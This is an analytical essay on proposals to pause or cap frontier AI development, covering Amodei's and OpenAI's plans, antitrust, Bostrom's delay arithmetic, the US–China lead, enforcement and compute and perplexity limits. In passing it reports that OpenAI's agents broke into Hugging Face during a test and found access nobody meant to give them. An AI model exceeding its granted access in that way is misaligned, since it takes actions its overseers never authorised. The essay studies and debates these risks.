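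On its own, a delay of this kind would postpone new capabilities by a few months without capping them. Amodei's other principles address this by allowing officials to lengthen the wait or block a model whose safeguards had fallen behind. Those powers could keep a limit in place for years, but a regulator would have to use them against the wishes of the labs.

The US lead over China also limits how long the US can wait alone. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, Freedom Bunker reports. A five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead. Amodei hopes to protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development,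 far more than the lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

### Whether the rules would favour the companies proposing them

Rules that cost every company the same amount can still favour the largest. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a lab with $500 million in revenue would spend 10% of it, while a lab with $50 billion would spend 0.1%. Established labs can also afford to help write the tests, and may steer them toward methods they already use. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it supervises.

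According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objected to Amodei's November essay on the grounds that the large labs would write the rules and shut out everyone else, and that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who could shut a lab down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* similarly accused the September essay of promoting "regulatory monopolies". Other critics point to Anthropic's financial interest. Its shares began trading 11 days before the November essay appeared, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the essay's warnings as a familiar sales pitch.

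The revenue and spending thresholds are a partial answer, because they would exempt most startups. They would still cover a challenger that spent over $1 billion on research, and only a company of roughly that size could compete at the frontier. However, a waiting period could hurt an established lab more than its rivals, because a lab that is ahead would have to keep its best new model out of capability research while competitors caught up.

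Amodei also rejects two protections that a purely self-interested company would want. He would let states pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they follow every rule. He would also limit officials by confining the June blocking power to the four risks and requiring safeguards against political favouritism. In November he asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent secretive decisions. These limits would help in court, though they wouldn't stop a government from appointing a regulator who favoured one lab.

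OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 gives the critics better evidence. It would have federal law override state law, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that provision much more developed than those on thresholds, measurements and assessors. If Congress enacted the override first, companies would get relief from state regulation before its federal replacement existed.

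Groups outside the labs want mandatory checks too. *Check Before Launch*, from the US think tank Third Way, considers letting CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, decide whether a model can be released. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would have the government carry out the main assessments and eventually assign private verifiers to each area of risk. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would hire their own independent evaluator. An evaluator that depends on a lab for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so ARI's arrangement better addresses the worry about capture.

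### Agreements among competitors

OpenAI's plans are harder to enforce than Amodei's because they specify less. According to IBTimes Australia, Reuters noted that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. His essay says that new capabilities may appear at a particular range of perplexity scores, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that this is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants developers to adopt. OpenAI's statement eight days later also names no number, verifier or penalty.

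This is a defensible first step, because labs can't agree on a numerical limit until they measure capability the same way. OpenAI has published its own results to help with that. It also says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. But with no one to verify compliance and no penalty for violations, a lab that secretly crossed the limit would risk little more than its reputation.

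Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, but each would still gain by speeding up, whatever its rivals did. A binding agreement could solve this, but competition law makes one risky.

US antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they produce. Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, without weighing their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Labs that jointly delayed their most profitable products could not be sure which approach a court would take. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation. An article in Lawfare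 calls a coordinated pause the most acute form of this problem.

Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is legally challenging, and he has asked for an antitrust exemption, Infobae reports. Another article in Lawfare suggests that Congress create a safe harbour for safety cooperation, perhaps modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The White House accord of September allows labs to meet and agree on safety standards, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. But the accord is voluntary and does not change the statutes, so it offers little protection if a state or a private company sues.

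A law requiring every lab to wait would avoid most of this trouble, because the labs would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. But passing such a law takes time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's view that labs should therefore work on voluntary standards in parallel.

### Whether any test could justify going ahead

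Critics who want a ban have a more basic objection: a limit that lifts when a system passes a test is only as good as the test, and they believe nobody has a test good enough for a system that could escape human control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Casar replied to Amodei's November essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

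A test that catches most dangerous models can still leave too much risk if the possible harm is severe enough. Suppose 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones while wrongly failing 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 10 dangerous ones and 855 safe ones would pass. The test would cut the share of dangerous models from 5% to about 1.2%, but if ten models passed, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 11%. A government could find that acceptable for models that might enable a serious cyberattack, but not for models that might cause human extinction.

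Nobody knows the tests' real error rates, and labs can influence the results. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could make them hard for an uncooperative lab to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and keeps another as its own policy. Lifland expects disputes over judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risk against their own profit.

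When test results are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's June framework, the government may block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, so a lab could go ahead if the tests were inconclusive. Under OpenAI's second principle, developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards, so the same results would hold the model back. If the critics are right about the tests, a regulator who applied OpenAI's principle strictly might approve nothing for years. The conditional limit would then amount to a halt, and Amodei's own objection that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first would apply again.

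## The case against restricting AI research

Opponents of limits have different views of AI. Some expect superintelligence to cure most diseases and think more people will die for every year it is delayed. Others think nobody is close to building it, so a ban would hold back useful software for no reason. These two arguments rest on opposite forecasts. Still others take the danger seriously but fear that governments would botch a pause or abuse the powers it gave them.

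### The cost of delay

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He wanted safety research to continue alongside development and called many of the worst risks "speculative".

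The benefits lost to a ban are speculative too, because they would come from stronger models that don't exist yet. Castro is right that AI already helps people, but that help comes from existing models, which MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using.

Opponents of restrictions often cite Europe as evidence that caution does economic harm. The policy analyst Adam Thierer told a congressional committee that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". But Europe also has less venture capital than the United States and a market split among many languages, so regulation can't explain all of the sector's weakness. Europe's best-known digital rules, such as its data protection law, also govern how companies use technology, not what they may research. If Thierer is right about Europe, rules on use can damage an industry too, which is a problem for opponents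 who would prefer them to limits on research.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates the harm of delaying superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about losing control of AI, and he still thinks superintelligence might kill everyone. But about 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to risk surgery.

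His simplest model gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people an average of only 60 more years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

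Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the wait that maximizes life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). A negative answer means no wait at all. Some examples:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
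|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting gains little, and if research reduces it quickly, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom would have labs reach human-level AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest during that pause because researchers would have the real system to study. MIRI's plan is almost the reverse, since it would stop development before anyone had such a system.

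The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether a lab can study dangerous AI safely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, whereas Bostrom's model treats testing as harmless because it assumes the catastrophe can only happen at launch. His plan also requires a lab to stop just when it is closest to succeeding. He notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a voluntary pause would not last long.

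In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects mainly that Bostrom's model covers only people alive now, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves those generations for later work, but Häggström finds the omission reckless in a paper that policymakers might read. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to risk extinction in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

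The arithmetic supports him because it has a consequence few people would accept. Bostrom allows x to stand for the expected share of people who die. The model would therefore justify building a machine that was certain to kill 97% of humanity, as long as the remaining 3% lived 1,400 years each.

The argument against delay would be stronger with evidence that superintelligence could reduce deaths soon after it arrived. Bostrom himself doubts that near-human AI would quickly do so, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach patients. If trials remain the bottleneck, delaying AI by a few years would lead to fewer deaths than one would estimate from the daily death toll. It would be just as important to know how quickly safety research reduces the risk, but nobody has measured this.

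### Losing the lead to China

President Trump's main argument is that the United States is in a race. A day after Amodei's September essay, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he agreed AI needs some regulation but gave no specifics, and that he argued winning would help with the risks.

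His June executive order, published in the Federal Register, attributes American leadership partly to the refusal to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome rules. On 19 November he extended the argument to treaties, telling a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that need careful management.

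The argument depends on how easily the United States could lose its lead, and estimates of that lead agree fairly well. Scher and colleagues estimated it at around six months in 2025. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put it at six to nine months in June 2026 (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Amodei said in November that it was rarely more than six to 12 months.

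While Sacks and Amodei both have policies to defend, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared when American and Chinese models reached the same scores on its capability index. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Comparisons of public models leave out the models that labs keep in-house, and METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead of its public ones. Chinese labs may be holding back better models too. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the whole field moves twice as fast, a company that stays six months behind is about twice as far behind in capability.

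A six-month gap means that if the United States stopped alone, China would need six months to reach the point where American labs had stopped. This weakens the case for a unilateral pause lasting years. But Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long anyone would then need to get from that point to superintelligence. Chinese labs might also slow down without newer American models to learn from.

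ITIF argues that China won't stop developing advanced AI "simply because the United States does". That is a good objection to the Sanders–Casar bill but a poor one to MIRI's proposal that both countries stop together.

Whether China would agree to that is uncertain. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position. But Xi has mostly called for cooperation in sharing AI, which is not an offer to stop. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he has promoted open-source models, offered help to developing countries and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

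The two presidents did agree on one point in November, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* attributes this to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The agreement is some evidence that rivals can accept a narrow rule. But an unwritten promise is a much smaller concession than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, and only a serious offer of mutual inspection would show whether China would accept it.

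Trump's claim that winning reduces the risk is partly right. A country with the best AI can find security flaws in its software before an enemy does, and it has more influence over other countries' rules. But if the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, building it in America does not reduce that danger. His administration's policy is also less focused on winning than his claim suggests. VOA reports that it allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China under licence, and such sales, like limits on research, can shrink a lead.

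### Regulating use instead of research

Some opponents reject the premise that AI threatens humanity. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the labs' warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, and said robots would not take over the world. Huang also considers the risks overblown, but his opinion is weak evidence by itself because a limit on training would make Nvidia's chips less valuable.

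Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, however fast labs improve their models, because hospitals, banks and governments change slowly and can decide how much control to give a machine. They want governments to prepare society to withstand accidents and misuse, and they distrust policies that try to keep the technology in a few hands.

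Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, doubts that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that governments should regulate AI products and leave research alone.

Under this approach, the law regulates harmful uses of AI, and a university can test a new training method without asking permission. A company that sells software for diagnosing cancer has to satisfy the medical regulator, whether the software uses a small model or the largest in the world. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans has to obey lending law, and breaking into a computer is a crime with or without AI. Regulators already know their own industries, and they don't have to predict what the next training run will produce.

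Regulating the use of AI instead of restricting research can miss harm that happens before there is a product. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no customer was using them and no industry regulator had a reason to be watching. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic also took place inside the company. A law on use could cover a lab's internal use of its own models, but then officials would be supervising research, which this approach is meant to avoid.

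Sacks thinks labs can decide for themselves when to slow down. After Amodei's September essay, he wrote that a lab whose unreleased models are frightening enough should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", The Straits Times reports. He added that labs have a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

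Liability makes companies more careful about harms they could pay for. It works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay more than it has. If a lab worth $1 trillion took a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $1 trillion, but its expected loss in court would be at most $10 billion. Courts couldn't impose even that loss after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

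The view of AI as an ordinary technology would become much harder to defend if models began to do well at open-ended work, such as choosing what to research. In METR's November tests, models still failed to design evaluations that its researchers found useful, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The doubling of pace at Anthropic counts against their view, although AI there mostly assists people. Rules on use may be enough if harm occurs only where people have given AI too much access, but the case for limits on development gets stronger if agents keep finding access that nobody meant to give them, as they did at OpenAI.

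LeCun's forecast also undermines the cost-of-delay argument. If today's methods won't lead to superintelligence, pausing them won't postpone the end of ageing.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

The people enforcing a limit could be dangerous too. Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, so Scher and colleagues would check compliance with their research ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. They would also have police and intelligence agencies search for chips, using tools such as electricity monitoring and inspections on demand.

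Bostrom warns that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. A global ban worries him most in this respect because its enforcers would have to operate everywhere. If one country banned AI work but exempted national security, the work could move from companies into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. Someone might even use the technology in a coup. In the United States, limits on research could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

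This objection assumes that governments would extend or misuse the powers they received. MIRI's researchers reply that the present race could concentrate power even more. Inspection also need not lead to tyranny. The International Atomic Energy Agency has checked nuclear sites for decades without policing physicists' conversations. But its inspectors can count physical objects such as fuel rods, which is not possible with ideas.

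How intrusive enforcement becomes depends partly on algorithmic progress. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²² after three years and 1.4 × 10²¹ after six. The last figure is below the level at which MIRI's draft requires any approval. Regulators would then have to monitor much smaller computers, unless they had stopped the research that produces the improvements, which would mean monitoring researchers more closely.

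A trial would be a better way than further argument to find out how much inspectors need to see. If they could verify a limit from records of chips and electricity use alone, most researchers would hardly notice it. If inspectors needed to read lab notes and messages, the civil-liberties objection would be very strong, even for people who fear superintelligence.

### What happens when a pause ends

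A cap on training runs does not stop engineers from making better chips or researchers from finding better methods. Bostrom worries about an overhang, a stock of unused hardware and ideas that labs could use all at once when the pause ended. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year and the hardware available for the largest run doubles each year. After a three-year pause, a lab could train with the equivalent of 6³ = 216 times as much compute as before. Without the pause, it would have reached that level gradually, and people could have learned from weaker systems along the way. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern it.

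The Sanders–Casar bill could be vulnerable to this because its temporary pause covers only large models, so labs might keep testing new methods on smaller ones. Scher and colleagues would cap training, restrict research on methods, and track new chips, which should leave much less to accumulate. Chips could still pile up, since people would keep buying them to run existing models.

Regulators could also lift the limit gradually. If they doubled the permitted compute every six months, labs would need almost four years to use up a 216-fold gain. This works only if the pause ends as planned. If a treaty collapsed, or a new government repealed the limit immediately, labs could use the whole gain at once.

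Chinese labs have stayed roughly seven months behind American ones since the United States restricted chip exports to China, which is some indirect evidence that researchers with too little hardware find ways to do more with it. It isn't a clean test, because Chinese companies still get some American chips and can learn from American models. Measuring how fast methods improve when researchers can run only small experiments would give better evidence. If most improvements can be confirmed only in large runs, a cap on training would also slow the progress of methods.

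Bostrom also fears that a pause could come too early. If nothing bad happened, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. A temporary pause could also become permanent if the people in charge chose to wait a little longer each time it was due to end.

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading lab uses its lead over competitors to work on safety. Such a pause requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He also thinks the United States and China might manage a short joint halt to large training runs if neither were ahead, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

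### Undesirable or impossible

Many of these objections are about whether governments should restrict AI, not whether they could. ITIF's argument about medical breakthroughs, Bostrom's death toll and Huang's confidence in the technology would matter just as much if a limit were easy to enforce. According to The Straits Times, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He takes for granted that strong rules would work, since rules that labs could ignore would not bankrupt them.

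The civil-liberties objection is also mostly about whether limits are desirable, rather than whether governments can enforce them, since a surveillance state might be very good at finding secret research. But in a democracy the objection also affects enforcement, because voters and courts may refuse the powers it needs. The government might then be unable to check whether labs comply with a limit it has set.

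Opponents who argue that restrictions are unrealistic make narrower claims. They say China would carry on, research would move abroad or underground, parties to a treaty would cheat, or officials could not write a workable safety standard. Someone can believe all of this and still wish for a pause. Bostrom comes close to that position. He grants that a well-executed pause before full deployment might be good, but lists more than a dozen ways a real one could go wrong. MIRI's researchers, by contrast, think the main obstacle to a halt is a lack of political will.

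Some of these obstacles depend on what governments do. Research is less likely to move abroad if the obvious destinations have joined the agreement, and cheating is less attractive if inspectors have a good chance of catching it. A government that is sure its rivals will cheat has little reason to sign, even if those rivals would have complied.

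## Where a limit can be drawn and how long it holds

A law that halts AI development, or requires approval for it, has to define a limit precisely enough for an inspector or court to tell whether a lab has exceeded it. Current proposals use training compute, measured capability, or perplexity (how well a model predicts text). Nobody can measure capability properly until a model exists, so compute and perplexity serve as substitutes that a lab can determine earlier.

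### Counting operations

A lab knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Outsiders can make a fair estimate too. Microsoft trained its MAI-Base-2 model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors for 38 days in August and September, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). If each processor did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (an assumed round number), the run took

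16,000 × 38 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is about 50 times MIRI's ceiling and five times the Sanders–Casar threshold. The assumed speed could be wrong by a factor of two without changing either verdict, and an inspector could do this sum without reading any of Microsoft's code.

However, the sum doesn't measure how good the model is. Microsoft claims that MAI-Base-2 was 4 to 12 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* stresses that this is the company's own figure. But even with a fourfold difference in efficiency, two labs that obeyed the same limit could end up with very different models.

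### How fast a compute limit erodes

The same problem appears over time as methods improve. If they improve by a factor g each year, a run of size C after t years gives the same result as a run of size C × gᵗ today. A limit of C therefore catches up with a present-day run of size F after

t = ln(F/C) / ln g

years. Take MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and suppose that the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶, which is 500 times as much.

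| Yearly improvement in methods (g) | A legal run after three years equals a run today of | Years until a legal run matches today's largest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.2 |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.5 |

The lowest rate has the most support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. One of the four, based on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, is about 3.2 times a year. However, that estimate is for the compute needed to run a model, while a training limit depends on the compute needed to train one.

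The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related each model's score S to its training compute F:

S = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate of k is the weak point, because Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. The resulting estimate of the yearly reduction in compute ranged from none to 50-fold. LLaMA 3.1 alone gave a 20-fold reduction, a result they were suspicious of but had no strong reason to exclude.

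The rates of 16 and 60 are assumptions for testing the limit. The rate of 16 is well inside the range that Ho and colleagues found, and 60 is slightly above it. If either is about right, governments would need to replace a fixed compute limit almost as soon as they had set up the inspections.

### Catching up and moving ahead

All these estimates measure how much less compute a lab needs to reproduce a result that someone has already achieved. This may be easier than reaching a new result, because a lab that follows knows the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on text that the stronger model wrote. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on such text from their calculation, so a lab that used this technique might catch up faster than they estimated. Once the lab matched the best existing model, it could no longer advance by copying others.

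Other evidence points toward slower erosion, because many improvements in method help mainly in large runs. An earlier estimate put the improvement in methods at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. Using small-scale measurements, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP could be only 20-fold over the same decade, or 1.35 times a year. Most of the large-scale gain came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer.

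The 1.35 can't be applied directly to a limit of 10²⁴, which is 100 million times larger than those small runs. But if gains are smaller at smaller scales, a lab confined to small runs would benefit less from new methods than a lab at the frontier does now. Ho and colleagues note the same possibility but lacked the data to test it. They assumed one rate for every scale, and the table above is based on the same assumption.

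A cap on training compute slows AI progress even as better methods erode it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the combined gain is 15-fold. A cap would stop the growth in compute but not the improvement in methods. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so progress would continue at ln 3 / ln 15, or about 40%, of its previous pace. If methods improved sixfold a year, it would continue at a little over half. This assumes that a cap doesn't change the pace of research on methods.

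A fixed compute limit would also erode fastest in the situation its supporters fear most. Tadepalli modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating through software alone, with no additional chips or human researchers. It did in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that share as a probability. The outcome depended more on the rate of efficiency gains than on all his other inputs together. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. His rate is mainly about running models, but if training methods improve at a similar speed, the limit would soon stop working in a world heading for runaway progress.

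### What a count of training compute leaves out

A lab can improve a model substantially after pretraining by fine-tuning it on examples of a particular task or by using reinforcement learning. If a law counts only the pretraining run, a lab can keep that run below the limit and do the rest of the training afterwards. Counting all training of the same weights closes this gap, but the regulator then has to track every later version of the model, including versions that other companies make from published weights.

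Reasoning at inference is harder to include in a limit because it is part of using the model. Newer reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of these models. Every later model that set a record on their scale was a reasoning model, so a regulator who watched only pretraining compute would have had little warning.

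Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, makes it unclear how much computation should count toward a limit. Suppose a large model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and a lab trains a model with 10 billion parameters on them. By the approximations used for training and inference, training the small model takes 6 × 10²² FLOP and writing the solutions takes another 2 × 10²³. Counting the solutions more than quadruples the total but leaves it well under 10²⁴. Neither figure includes the large model's own training, which may have taken thousands of times more. A law could count that as well, but then almost any small model that learned from a large one would be over the limit. A company that bought the solutions from a lab might not know how large the model that wrote them was.

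### Perplexity

The limit that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed would avoid part of this problem by measuring what pretraining achieves instead of what it consumes. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that it gave to the tokens that really did come next:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)]

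Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms add up to −4.6. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives an exponent of 1.15, so the perplexity is about 3.2, equivalent to choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Labs usually quote the exponent, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, and measure it on text held out from training.

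In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later techniques mostly draw them out. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could also make good use of written reasoning. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing what he calls groundbreaking mathematical results. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

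He favors the measure partly because it lasts. The benchmarks used for GPT-2 are useless for today's models, but researchers can still score both generations on how well they predict text. A lab can also track the score throughout training, so a rule could require the lab to stop at a certain value. Better pretraining methods would not weaken this limit as they weaken a compute cap, because a lab using them would reach the limit with fewer chips. For a similar reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

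The most serious drawback Pachocki himself lists is that perplexity captures only pretraining. Written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its score. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own graph, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have let OpenAI develop several generations of reasoning models without reaching it. One possible complication is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, and the graph may not correct for this.

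Token splitting also makes it hard to compare labs. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, so that each has a total loss of 200 over the whole text. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. A limit of 0.9 would stop the first model and permit the second. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the length of the text:

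bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example would score 0.29.

Even with this correction, a regulator would have to choose which text to use. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal codebase, which outsiders cannot normally see. Microsoft could report a comparable score for its new model only because OpenAI let it use the same data and both companies split text the same way. That score, 0.819, was close to the one for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A public test set would let anyone with access to a model's probabilities check the result, but labs could train on it and improve their scores through memorization. A regulator could keep a test set secret and run the test itself. Even then, a lab could evade a limit based on code by leaving most code out of pretraining and adding it in a later stage.

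A regulator who lowered the log-perplexity limit in equal steps would also be permitting larger and larger advances. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, and nobody knows how low the score can go. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.78 would remove a tenth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.64 to 0.62 would remove half of the avoidable error that remained. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

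Some critics doubt that a limit can rest on any single number. OpenAI's later statement on limits describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ". Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that even human IQ ranks people without measuring an amount of anything, much as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by which one scratches which. That is a good reason to distrust the spacing between successive limits, but a weaker objection to having a limit, since a regulator only needs to know whether a model is above or below it.

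However, a line is useful only if the ranking matches what people worry about, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Ho and colleagues could predict most benchmark results fairly well from one number per model, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. thezvi grants that perplexity and mathematical ability improved together at OpenAI but asks how much of this is only because everything improves over time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI can report that a model at 0.76 did original mathematics, but it has no theory for predicting what a model at 0.69 will do.

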